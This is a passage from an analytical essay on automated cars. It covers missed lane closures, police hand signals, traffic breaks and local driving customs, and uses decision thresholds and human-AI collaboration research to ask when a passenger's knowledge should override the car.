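The autumn incidents look mostly like inference gaps. According to the November recall notice, the system was "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, and cones marked the lanes that the three cars entered on 9 November. The Burlingame case is less certain because news reports of the closure don't establish what the cars had detected.

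So at most six of the 24 incidents are good evidence for the argument's second premise, that the automated system lacks some of the context. The others are evidence that a person's ordinary reading of a scene was better than the car's. That is a reason to have a person involved for now, but it will weaken as the car's recognition improves.

In Slade's ride, only the last premise failed. He could tell that the car was in the wrong place and was not acting on the cones, but he had no way to take over the driving.

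### What a driver remembers of a road

People who drive a road regularly remember things that no sensor can detect on the day. They know which lane backs up before a concert, where the low sun blinds drivers in October, and which farm gate tractors come out of. Some of this knowledge is months old, but it can be useful without being very reliable.

The truck on the motorway shows why. Suppose the commuter passed the road crew at eight in the morning and is now coming back at six in the evening. Let *q* be the probability that the lane is still closed. If it is, the truck will pull out with probability 0.9, and if it isn't, with probability 0.02. The overall probability is

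*p* = 0.9*q* + 0.02(1 − *q*).

Slowing down was the better choice whenever *p* exceeded 1/30. Solving for *q* gives a threshold of about 1.5 per cent. The commuter may be nearly sure that the crew has gone home and still be right to slow down, because the penalty for slowing down is so small. A response with a larger penalty needs a more recent memory to justify it. If leaving the motorway carries a penalty of 20 and running into the closure carries a penalty of 40, the detour is worthwhile only when *q* is above one half.

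Familiarity also has drawbacks, which psychologists have measured in driving simulators. In *Driving on familiar roads*, Charlton and Starkey (2013) had people drive the same simulated road repeatedly over about three months. The drivers became better at spotting a car model they had been asked to look for, but they missed other changes along the route. In *Route familiarity breeds inattention*, Yanko and Spalek (2013) found that drivers trained on a route beforehand reacted more slowly to sudden hazards than drivers who were new to it, which they attributed to inattention.

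The result most relevant to road works comes from *Do familiarity and expectations change perception?* (Martens and Fox, 2007). As participants got to know a simulated road, they looked at its traffic signs for less and less time. When the experimenters then changed who had priority at a junction, many participants failed to respond properly because they acted on what they had learned to expect instead of on the sign.

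Road works are a change of this kind, and how much a driver's knowledge of the road helps depends heavily on how recently they drove it. A commuter who passed the crew this morning is better prepared than a stranger, but one who last used the road a week ago may be worse prepared, because they expect three open lanes and have mostly stopped reading the signs.

The people in these experiments were steering. Someone in an automated car has even less reason to look at a familiar road, so the loss of attention may well be larger, but that is a guess until somebody measures it. If it is right, the people who know a road best will often be the least ready to take over on it.

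### What a fleet can remember

One car's encounter with a hazard can change the maps of a whole fleet within a day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes how an empty Waymo car came upon an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. According to a recall notice from NHTSA, Waymo introduced an interim remedy the same day, tightening the weather limits on its operations and updating the maps of all affected vehicles.

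A month later the company suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, and SFist reported that its cars were still having trouble with flooded roads. A map can store the location of one flood, but the next storm will flood other streets, and the first car to reach them needs to recognise deep water itself.

A fleet can update its map during ordinary driving in roughly the same way for cones as for water. Each car compares what it detects with its stored map and reports any mismatch. A central system collects the reports for that stretch of road, decides whether they agree and sends a correction to the fleet. The company has to choose how many matching reports to require. Suppose its cars pass a given point every ten minutes on average and it waits for three matching reports. On average, the correction will be ready half an hour after the crew sets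 out its cones, and the first three cars will have had no warning. Acting on a single report cuts the average wait to ten minutes, but one car that misreads a shadow could then close a lane for the whole fleet. After the crew removes the cones, the map will continue to show them until the same number of cars have reported the change.

Three reports are also weaker evidence than they appear, because cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes. If each car misread a scene once in a hundred times, and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong only once in a million. But Waymo's incidents came in groups: five on one day in April, seven on one day in May, and three on each of two days in November. Three human drivers could also follow one another into a closure, but a fourth might well notice the signs, whereas a fourth car with identical software probably would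 not.

Such errors can get into the shared record. If a car drives along a closed lane without recognising the closure, its data look like normal traffic in an open lane. Fleet cars using a lane are therefore evidence that it has reopened only if they would have avoided it while it was closed. On 18 May, the tracks of seven cars could have wrongly suggested that the lane was open, and a passenger who had noticed the cones would have been a better source.

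Fleet memory is most useful for things that the cars recognise easily but one commuter could never see often enough to learn, such as the usual speed on a bend or the time at which a street fills with parked vans. It helps least with scenes that the software gets wrong every time, so an outsider's report is most valuable for those.

### Live data from the people who close the road

The people who close a lane know about it before any car can detect it. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC7 Los Angeles that transport agencies doing freeway construction are feeding data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. He wants companies and agencies to share more of this data.

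The main American format for road works data is the Work Zone Data Exchange, which the US Department of Transportation started. An entry gives where and when the works begin and end and the status of each lane, and it can also record whether workers are present. A car company matches the coordinates to its own map and marks the lane as closed. On the motorway with the truck, one such entry would have given the car everything the commuter knew about the closure.

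The weak point is that crews do not always follow the plan. A closure planned for ten may start at eleven because of rain or a late truck, and the crew may shut the left lane when the schedule lists the right one. The format allows for this by distinguishing verified times and positions from estimates. Some agencies also use arrow boards that transmit their location when a worker switches them on, so the report reflects the actual closure. But a feed includes only the works that someone reports, and a water company repairing a burst pipe at midnight may not report anything. A coordinate that is 30 metres out can also put the closure on a parallel road.

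A car can use even a doubtful feed because the errors are not equally serious. If the feed lists a lane as closed but the cameras detect no cones, the car loses a few seconds by keeping out of it. If the feed lists the lane as open but the cameras detect cones, the car should follow the cones. The feed can therefore add closures but can't override what the car detects on the spot.

California has a separate channel for emergencies under new state rules, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced on 28 April. The rules let local emergency officials send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone, Sierra Daily News reported. Cars already inside must leave and no others may enter. Companies have two minutes to direct their fleets out of the zone or away from it, according to California Insider's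 *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car at 65 mph covers three and a half kilometres in that time, so cars near the zone may still enter before they receive the order. The zones are meant for public safety incidents and would not ordinarily cover scheduled road works, but they show that officials can pass what they know to a whole fleet within minutes when the law provides a way to do it.

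### Recognising a layout that nobody reported

When no report of road works has reached the car, it depends on what it can detect. Road works are rare in ordinary driving data, which makes them hard to learn. *ROADWork* (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a large collection of work zone images. General-purpose vision models did badly on these images. Detectors trained on the collection scored 32 points higher in average precision, a standard measure of detection that runs from 0 to 100. Models that describe pictures in words also struggled with work zones until they had similar training.

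So a good part of the problem is a shortage of examples, and companies with large fleets can collect them quickly. Once the software has detected the cones, it must still work out which lane they close, and the planner must give the closure more weight than the inconvenience of merging. Waymo's June update addressed all of this and may have prevented many incursions, but its cars still entered closed lanes at least 11 more times that autumn.

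The update was supposed to make the car slow down when it detected that it *might* be in a construction zone, whereas Slade's car sped up. This part of the update deserves wider use because it doesn't require the car to interpret the layout correctly. Lower speed also makes a mistake less dangerous and gives a remote assistant, or a police officer at the roadside, more time to correct it.

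## Knowledge of people: gestures, instructions and local habits

A police officer at the roadside can correct a car's mistake only if the car responds to what the officer does. Along with the written rules, human drivers learn what a wave means, whom it is for, and who usually goes first at a junction in their town. They can work out some of this from the scene, but they have to know the rest already.

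### An officer waves cars through a red light

Suppose a burst water main has flooded half a junction while the traffic lights keep running their normal cycle. An officer in the middle holds one palm up to the cross street and, with her other arm, beckons the cars facing a red light. An automated car is at the front of that queue. Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, her instruction takes precedence over the light. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-scene datasets, also gives an officer's instruction the highest priority in traffic. To follow her instruction, the car has to recognise the gesture, work out whom it addresses, and judge whether she has the authority to give it.

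The software has to compare several frames to recognise a gesture, because in a single frame an arm halfway through a beckoning sweep can look just like an arm held out to stop traffic. The same movement may also mean different things in different countries.

It is harder to tell here whom each instruction is for, because the officer is giving two opposite ones at once. A driver works out which one applies from where her face and chest point, and from whether the car alongside starts to move. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) proposes adding microphones, so that a car can use whistles and sirens to help match a gesture to the vehicle it is meant for. Automated cars can also misjudge what another road user wants from them. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then moved off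 too early, and mentioned a feature meant to keep its cars from holding up buses.

A uniform, a reflective vest or a patrol car parked across a lane suggests authority, but none of these is conclusive. A road worker may wear the same vest without controlling the junction, and a passer-by in a T-shirt may be directing traffic competently after the lights have failed. A resident might know that the man in the plain jacket is the volunteer who stops cars outside the school every morning, which no camera could detect. People without authority can still be useful. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) point out in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* that a pedestrian may see something hidden from the driver.

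How sure the car needs to be depends on whether the gesture means go or stop. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that driving through a red light into cross traffic has a penalty of 100, and sitting still when the officer wants the car to go has a penalty of 1. Let *r* be the probability that the wave is genuine, meaning that it is a "go" signal, is for this car, and comes from someone who has stopped the cross traffic. Going has an expected penalty of 100(1 − *r*) and waiting has one of *r*, so going is better only when *r* exceeds 100/101, or about 99 per cent. For a stop signal at a green light, driving past a genuine signal has a penalty of 100 and stopping for a mistaken one has a penalty of 1, so stopping is better whenever the signal has more than about a 1 per cent chance of being genuine.

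A car should therefore stop for almost anybody, and a person's authority matters mainly when they wave the car forward against the rules. Software that made each of the three judgements correctly 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all three right only 86 per cent of the time. To reach 99 per cent overall, it would need about 99.7 per cent on each. Human drivers reach that accuracy by using other evidence, such as cross traffic that has visibly stopped or a car ahead that has just gone through safely. A planner could use this evidence too, since it already tracks those cars.

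A car may understand an instruction perfectly and still be unable to follow it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what happens if the police divert a robotaxi onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. The officer can suspend a traffic rule but can't extend the car's operational design domain, and she probably doesn't know where it ends.

### An instruction lasts longer than the gesture

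Drivers stopped by a traffic officer's raised palm still have to wait if she lowers her hand, turns round or is hidden by a passing lorry.

On 20 November 2026, Waymo announced a recall over officers directing traffic, together with the one over closed lanes. The recall over officers followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer from it. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If that is right, the car recognised and obeyed the officer's signal, but stopped obeying it once it could no longer detect her.

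Planning software makes a new plan several times a second, largely from what the sensors currently detect. If an officer directing traffic stops the car's lane, the software needs to store that instruction and have a rule for when it expires, perhaps when she gives a new signal or drives away. If the instruction is stored for too long, the car could sit at a green light ten minutes after she has left.

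This failure does not meet the test for a context gap, because the car already had the decisive information and had acted on it moments earlier. A passenger who had watched the officer would still have known to wait and could have helped, but only in the second or two before the car moved. Waymo finished the software update for this fault on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

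That same day, just south of San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass police on Interstate 280, the incident California cited in its freeway ban. California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break to clear debris from the road. In this manoeuvre, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which opens a gap in the traffic ahead.

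Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes the video, filmed from the front row of the traffic. The Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. One patrol car swerved into the opening, and the Waymo eventually moved back into line. Rivers adds that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder. Maxwell's *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (2026) dates the episode four days later than the highway patrol did, and notes that the car came dangerously close to a patrol car and at one point had its indicator on.

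A driver can respond correctly to a traffic break without knowing the local custom. Traffic breaks are familiar to people who drive a lot on Californian freeways but obscure to many others. Hogan had never heard of them when he moved to California, and he writes that his first one confused him. He saw police cars swerving in front of him with their lights on and worked out that the officers didn't want anyone to pass, so he slowed down and stayed behind them.

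The Waymo's problem was therefore mainly an inference gap, since its sensors had very probably registered the patrol cars and their lights. Engineers could now add a rule against passing a patrol car that is weaving across the lanes. The rule would work for traffic breaks without requiring the car to infer anything, but it would be less useful when officers improvise something else.

Another possible explanation is that the planner gave a lot of weight to progress and treated the stationary queue as an obstruction to go round, as robotaxis routinely do with double-parked vans. The software might then have identified the police correctly and still scored the opening as worth trying. The car's hesitation is consistent with either explanation, and a video from outside the car can't show which is right.

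The car did lack one piece of context, the debris on the road ahead. The highway patrol told NBC Bay Area that it had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident. Since July, California has required companies to staff an emergency line on which first responders can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, but an officer holding back several lanes of traffic while driving is unlikely to make a phone call. Information about the debris would have given the car a reason to hold back, but the human drivers in the queue probably didn't know about it either, and they still held back.

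Putting a patrol car in the gap finally worked, because the software then only had to detect an obstacle instead of interpreting an instruction. This took several officers and slow traffic. Hogan has seen a single trooper control six lanes. In that situation, a robotaxi that got past the one patrol car would be driving on a stretch of road that the crew believed was empty.

### What the gesture benchmarks measure

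Companies publish little about how well their software recognises gestures. Most of the public evidence concerns vision-language models, which take in pictures or video and answer in words.

Bossen and colleagues filmed one actor making eight gestures or combinations of gestures, including "reverse", "follow" and "hail", against a white wall one or two metres from the camera. They cut the videos into eight-frame clips, each about a quarter of a second long, and used three small models to sort the clips into nine classes. They scored the results by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's uses of a label that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

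| Source of the answers | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions by licensed drivers | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Each model erred mostly by overusing one answer. Qwen2 answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 pieces, and VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail" for 53. A car that relied on Qwen2 would often stop unnecessarily, and a robotaxi that relied on VideoLLaMA2 would often pull over for people who weren't hailing it.

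The human score is a poor measure of how well drivers understand an officer at a junction. A quarter of a second is often too short to show a whole gesture, which lowered the score, but the drivers had seen the full videos and their titles, which raised it. The models are also out of date. The researchers chose ones that could run offline on a single graphics card, which excluded ChatGPT-4o, then a leading model. Models have improved too much since April 2025 for these scores to show that a car in late 2026 is unable to recognise a raised palm.

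A more lasting criticism is that the test covers only a small part of what happens at a junction where an officer directs traffic. The actor is alone and faces the camera. When he stops one driver while waving others past, only the gesture meant for the camera is scored. Because no one else is present, the test doesn't check whether a system can tell who has the authority to direct traffic. The same researchers recorded 18 videos of police directing real traffic during a bicycle race, some with several officers at one junction, but released them without labels and did not use them for the scores.

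Later work separates some of these tasks. *SafeGesture* (2026) gives a model an image of a hand gesture together with a scenario, and scores its naming of the gesture separately from its choice of a safe action. Researchers can then tell whether the model misidentified the gesture or identified it but chose the wrong response. However, a single image captures a raised palm better than a beckoning sweep. Mishra and colleagues had earlier built a recogniser specifically for authorised traffic controllers, which addresses who is signalling as well as what the signal is.

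Specialised recognisers are more promising for formal police signals. They typically represent the officer as a moving skeleton of joints and learn the small, fixed set of signals used by one country's police. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026) does this for Chinese traffic police. It is a selective recogniser that can withhold an answer when the evidence is unreliable, and the paper also examines the effects of low light and motion blur. Withholding an answer is right when a "go" signal needs 99 per cent confidence, provided the car has something sensible to do while it waits.

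Training data remain a weak point. One public dataset of Chinese police signals consists of 21 acted videos, some filmed indoors. Its labels are deliberately set to start late to give models time to gather evidence, but *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* warns that this may encourage models to recognise gestures late. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in each second of delay.

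Bossen and colleagues describe a different defect in ordinary traffic recordings. If an officer beckons while the light is green, the recording doesn't show whether the driver obeyed the officer or the light. A network trained on many such clips may learn to follow the light, and its developers won't find out until an officer's gesture conflicts with it.

Gestures are also rare, so even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Bossen and colleagues cite an estimate that pedestrians communicate explicitly in 2.7 per cent of crossings, and *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (2025) found gestures directed at the vehicle in only 23 of 346 street videos. Suppose pedestrians gesture in 2.7 per cent of crossings, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those gestures but wrongly reports one in 5 per cent of the other crossings. Two out of three of its reports will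 be false. ChatGPT-4o made this kind of error in an informal trial, describing a girl walking with her arms at her sides as raising one of them.

### Yielding without a gesture

Road users mostly settle who goes first without hand signals. Pedestrians usually decide from how the car is moving, before they are close enough to make eye contact with the driver. AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues found in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) that over 90 per cent of people could not make out a driver's gaze from 15 metres away, or see the driver at all from 30. An automated car with no driver to look at is therefore at less of a disadvantage than the many people who believe in eye contact might expect, since it can brake early and visibly.

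An automated car can also send signals by accident. *The Trouble with Autopilots* (Brown and Laurier, 2017) analysed publicly available videos of Tesla's Autopilot and Google's self-driving car. It found that drivers communicate through the movement of their cars, and that people around an automated car interpret its movements in the same way. For example, a car that leaves a long gap at a merge appears to be offering it to another driver. If the software was only keeping its standard distance and then closes the gap, the car has misled that driver.

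Cefkin and her Nissan colleague Vinkhuyzen studied how people coordinate on the road and concluded in *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that a car has to behave acceptably to others as well as safely and legally. For example, The New York Times reported in 2015 that one of Google's cars couldn't get through a junction with stop signs on all four sides in 2009, because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely and they kept inching forward.

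Better software did not quickly remove the difficulty. In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen examined videos of Waymo cars and Tesla's FSD and found cars that failed to yield to others and cars that failed to go when others yielded to them. These studies depend on clips that people chose to upload, and people upload awkward moments more often than smooth ones, so the videos can show how an exchange fails but not how often this happens.

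Most of these breakdowns are inference gaps. Positions and speeds show that another driver is yielding, and the car measures both better than a person does. Networks trained on recorded driving can learn to recognize yielding from them. A person's knowledge of the town matters when the same movements mean different things in different places.

### The Pittsburgh left

In most of the United States, a driver turning left at a green light has to wait for oncoming traffic. In Pittsburgh, the first driver in the queue often turns as soon as the light changes, and the oncoming driver lets it happen. Residents call this the Pittsburgh left. It is useful on narrow streets without a turning lane, where one waiting car can hold up everyone behind it. It is illegal unless the oncoming driver gives way.

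Suppose an automated car is waiting to go straight on at a junction in Pittsburgh, opposite a car that is indicating left. When the light turns green, the automated car can pause for a second, at a penalty of 1, or go at once, with a penalty of 30 if the other car turns across its path. As with the truck on the motorway, pausing is better when the probability of the turn exceeds about 3.3 per cent. If that probability is 40 per cent at this junction and 1 per cent in the rest of the country, the car should pause here, but doing so elsewhere would waste a little time.

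A prediction model trained on the whole country could easily get this wrong. If 2 per cent of its examples come from Pittsburgh and it has no input for location, it will estimate the probability at about 1.8 per cent everywhere and drive straight off. This is a true context gap, because the two scenes may look identical until the other car moves, and the difference lies in how people in this town behave. A driver from Ohio would make the same mistake, whereas Hogan could get through his first traffic break without knowing anything about traffic breaks.

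A resident in the passenger seat knows the local habit, but a fleet can learn it too. If its cars count how often the first driver waiting to turn left goes early at each junction, a few hundred observations will distinguish a junction where this happens 40 per cent of the time from one where it happens 1 per cent of the time, and the company can store the result on the map. This works less well in a town the fleet has just entered, where a resident's knowledge would be most useful.

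Written rules are easier to transfer. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li et al., 2024) describes LLaDA, a system that adapts a driving plan to a new place. It takes the plan and a description of the situation, finds the relevant passages in the local driver's handbook, and uses a language model to revise the plan to comply with them. In tests on recorded driving data, the adapted plans scored better than those of the baseline planners. This approach could adapt a California car's plan to New York City, which generally forbids turning right on red. It would not find the Pittsburgh left, because that custom ignores the handbook's rules on who has to give way.

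Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether a fleet's operator has missed a local fact or decided to disregard it. Waymo's cars collected 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, according to data that Maxwell cites, and 577 of them came from a single stretch of kerb near Pier 39. A taxi driver would probably have stopped using that kerb after the second ticket. But the fines averaged about $115, and Waymo may have thought this an acceptable price for a convenient place to stop. If so, telling the cars about the parking rule would make no difference.

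### Habits that a car is better off without

Many local habits are illegal, and some kill people. A car that has never learned them may well drive better than the residents. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring local customs, but it makes it hard to argue that a car must drive like a local to be safe.

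Many American drivers roll through stop signs, and Tesla tried copying the habit. Its FSD software had an option to do so at up to 5.6 mph at junctions with stop signs on all sides, if the car detected no other road users nearby and a few other conditions held. After discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 and disabled the feature. The regulator's position was easy to defend because a full stop protects a pedestrian whom the driver or the camera has missed.

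The objection is a good reason for a car not to imitate bad habits, but the car still needs to know about them to drive safely, because other people will keep driving that way whatever it does. The automated car opposite the left-turning driver needs to expect the Pittsburgh left to avoid a collision, even though it never has to make one itself. Similarly, a car that always stops fully at stop signs should still allow for a driver behind who expects it to roll through.

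Customs for yielding at a narrow bridge or a crowded merge are mostly legal, so the objection hardly applies to them. The law may not specify who goes first, and a car that can't work this out with other drivers will block the road or force its way through.

Tolerated speeding is the hardest case because a car can't both keep up with traffic and obey the limit. In 2014 the lead software engineer of Google's project told Reuters that its cars could exceed the limit by up to 10 mph when the traffic around them did, because going more slowly could be dangerous. This argument has some merit. If a car keeps to 65 mph while the next lane moves at 75 with 20 cars in every mile, about 200 cars will pass it each hour, and drivers who come up behind it will have to change lanes. But a car at 75 mph has a third more kinetic energy in a crash than one at 65.

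Local knowledge doesn't help in choosing between those two risks. The car's sensors measure the speed of the surrounding traffic within seconds, so the remaining difference is one of values, as with the nervous passenger.

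## When a person's knowledge should override the machine

Executive control depends on people noticing when something they know would change the car's decision, which was the fourth premise of the argument. Psychologists studied much the same skill long before automated cars existed, because doctors and parole boards already had formulas they could follow or overrule.

### Broken legs and false exceptions

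In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. He also described a case in which anyone should overrule a formula. An equation that uses a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. The doctor's prediction for tonight will be better, however well the equation has predicted the professor's other evenings.

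The lane closure behind the bend is a broken-leg case. It is rare, other people could confirm it, and it leaves little doubt about what the truck will do. Most of what a passenger notices is weaker evidence. The truck driver may look tired, or the motorway may seem unusually quiet for a Tuesday, and either can feel like a good reason to overrule the car.

In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the few studies in which clinicians saw a formula's conclusion and could replace it with their own. In all of them, the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the formula. Some cases were real exceptions to the formula, but the clinicians saw too many exceptions, and more of their changes were wrong than right. Dawes and his colleagues thought that clinicians who overruled the formula less often might beat it, though nobody had tested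 this properly.

People may see too many exceptions partly because they misjudge what a formula leaves out. The car has no input for a truck driver's tiredness, but some drivers in its training recordings were tired, so its 2 per cent estimate already includes the average effect of tiredness. If one driver in ten is tired, and tired drivers pull out 50 per cent more often than the others, then noticing that this driver is tired should raise the estimate to about 2.9 per cent, which is still below the 3.3 per cent at which the car should slow down. By contrast, knowing that the lane is closed raises the estimate to 90 per cent.

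### What a private fact is worth

A fact that only one party has is useful to the decision only if it leads to a better action. In the truck example, the car would hold its speed without the commuter's fact, at a true expected penalty of 27. With the fact, it would slow down, at a penalty of 1, so the fact is worth 26.

If the truck's indicator had been flashing, the car might have estimated the chance of a lane change at 40 per cent and slowed down anyway. The commuter's knowledge would still raise that estimate to 90 per cent, but it wouldn't help, because the car would slow down either way. A passenger can therefore be right, and surprised at how little information the car has, and still have no reason to step in.

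*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) presents a general framework for measuring how much the information a person or machine holds could improve a decision beyond what the other already uses. By that standard, counting everything passengers know that the map doesn't show would greatly overstate their usefulness.

### A rule for stepping in

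Passengers are rarely certain of their facts, and stepping in carries its own risks. A simple rule takes both into account. Let *p* now be the probability that the person's fact is true, and *L* the loss if it is true and the machine carries on. Stepping in averts that loss with probability *s*. If the fact is false, stepping in causes a loss *c*, such as from a needless stop that surprises the driver behind. Whether or not the fact is true, the handover also adds a loss *h*, because for a moment neither person nor machine has full control.

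Leaving the machine alone has an expected loss of *pL*. Stepping in has an expected loss of

*p*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*c* + *h*.

Stepping in is better when this is smaller than *pL*, which rearranges to

*p* > (*c* + *h*) / (*sL* + *c*).

The rule gives the earlier threshold of 1/30 for slowing down behind the truck when the loss is 30, the fixed cost is 1, being wrong adds no cost and the manoeuvre always works.

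All numbers in the examples below are illustrative. With *L* = 100, *c* = 5 and *h* = 2, the threshold depends heavily on whether the person can still do anything useful.

| Chance that stepping in averts the loss (*s*) | Stepping in is better when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.02 | never |

A passenger who is watching the road and has ten seconds to spare might have an *s* of 0.8, and should act even on a suspicion that is probably wrong. Someone who looks up from a phone at the last moment might have an *s* of 0.1, and should act only if the suspicion has close to an even chance of being right. At 0.02, the expected benefit of a handover is no greater than its downside, so the passenger shouldn't take over even when certain. The value of *s* depends largely on how long people take to regain control, which experimenters have measured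 in detail.

The threshold also depends on how the person steps in. If a motorcycle is close behind, braking hard for no reason could cause a crash. Raising *c* from 5 to 40 to reflect this moves the threshold from 0.08 to 0.35, even for a passenger with an *s* of 0.8. Asking the car to ease off a little might have a *c* of 1, no handover cost and an *s* of 0.5, which would put the threshold at 0.02.

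A commuter using this rule also has to allow for the chance that the car already has the information. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the lane is closed, but thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the closure is on the car's map. Taking over is useful only if the lane is closed and the car lacks the information, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 per cent. With plenty of time she should still take over, but with an *s* of 0.1 she should not. If a screen showed the closed lane on the car's map, she would not have to guess whether the car had the information.

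### Rare gaps and false alarms

If real context gaps are rare, even a perceptive passenger who steps in will usually be wrong. Suppose a passenger could intervene at 1,000 moments, 10 of which involve a real gap. A passenger who spots 80 per cent of the real gaps and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other 990 moments would intervene correctly 8 times and wrongly about 50 times, so only about 14 per cent of the interventions would be right.

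The passenger's interventions may still be worthwhile despite this seemingly poor record. With the values used above and an *s* of 0.8, each correct intervention reduces the loss by 78 on average and each false alarm adds 7, so the passenger reduces the total loss over the 1,000 moments by about 280. With an *s* of 0.1, each correct intervention reduces the loss by only 8, and the same passenger increases the total loss by about 280.

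The balance also changes as cars improve. If better maps and software reduced the real gaps from 10 to 1 in every 1,000 moments, the same passenger, with an *s* of 0.8, would save about 60 and waste about 350. To remain useful, they would have to cut their false alarms from 5 per cent to below 1 per cent, so habits that help now may do harm in a later car.

### What people do with information an algorithm lacks

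In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong studied people who sometimes had information that an algorithm lacked. Online participants forecast demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's forecasts. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weights each time, whether or not they had valuable information of their own.

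For example, an algorithm might forecast sales of 100 while a manager expects 140. If the manager knows about a promotion that the algorithm has no data on, the right forecast may be close to 140. If the 140 is only a hunch, the forecast should stay close to 100. A manager who always averages the two forecasts will predict 120, which is wrong in both cases. In the experiment, this habit increased prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

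Two changes reduced people's errors. In a second experiment, participants could see which facts the algorithm used, though not how it used them, and their errors fell by 25 per cent. In a third, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and errors fell by 34 per cent.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It compares asking people for their own forecast with asking how much the algorithm should adjust for information it hasn't used. In its models, asking for an adjustment gives more accurate predictions when human judgement contains random error, because a complete forecast also includes the person's errors about things the algorithm estimates well. A passenger asked whether overtaking is safe must judge the truck's speed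 and distance as well as remember the closure, and the car measures speed and distance far better.

Reminding people to think about missing facts is less dependable. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) tested prompts that encouraged people to consider what a model could not observe. The prompts changed how people combined the model's output with their own information, but had mixed effects on accuracy. The paper suggests that practice with immediate feedback may matter, which few drivers get.

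People do better when their advantage is large and easy to see. In an online experiment, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. An AI model estimated the same prices from the street, the city, the size and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. All the participants had those details, and 48 also saw a photograph, which the model did not have. Each person made an estimate, then saw the model's and adjusted it.

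| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person adjusting the AI's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People with photographs made much worse estimates than the model when working alone, but they improved the model's estimates by about 9 per cent. Without photographs, they made no statistically detectable improvement. This is good evidence for the idea behind executive control, that someone who is worse than a machine at a task overall can still improve its results. Picking the more accurate of the human and model estimates for every house would have reduced the model's error by about $62,000, but people with photographs reduced it by only about $15,000.

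### Counting the same evidence twice

In an experiment, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't use. The history improved diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently improve them. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), this was because radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and ignored the overlap between the two.

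Overlapping evidence can mislead a passenger too. Suppose brake lights come on far ahead, and the passenger sees them and also feels the car slow down in response to them. If a blockage had a 1 per cent chance beforehand and the lights make the odds ten times higher, the right estimate is about 9 per cent. A passenger who treats the car's slowing as separate and equally strong evidence will multiply the odds by ten again and reach about 50 per cent. For someone with an *s* of 0.1, that mistaken estimate is high enough to justify grabbing the wheel under the rule, but 9 per cent is far too low.

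*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this problem in general. In its model, a team's accuracy depends on how much the worker's information overlaps with the AI's, how well she allows for the overlap, and how much weight she gives the AI. A more capable AI can make the team less accurate, perhaps because it already uses more of what the worker knows, which gives her more chances to count the same information twice. The paper recommends training AI to supply what people lack and helping people trust it the right amount.

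*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model in which people with private information add value only within a certain range of AI capability. That range narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's. For a commuter, the overlap grows when a road agency starts sending its closures directly to cars.

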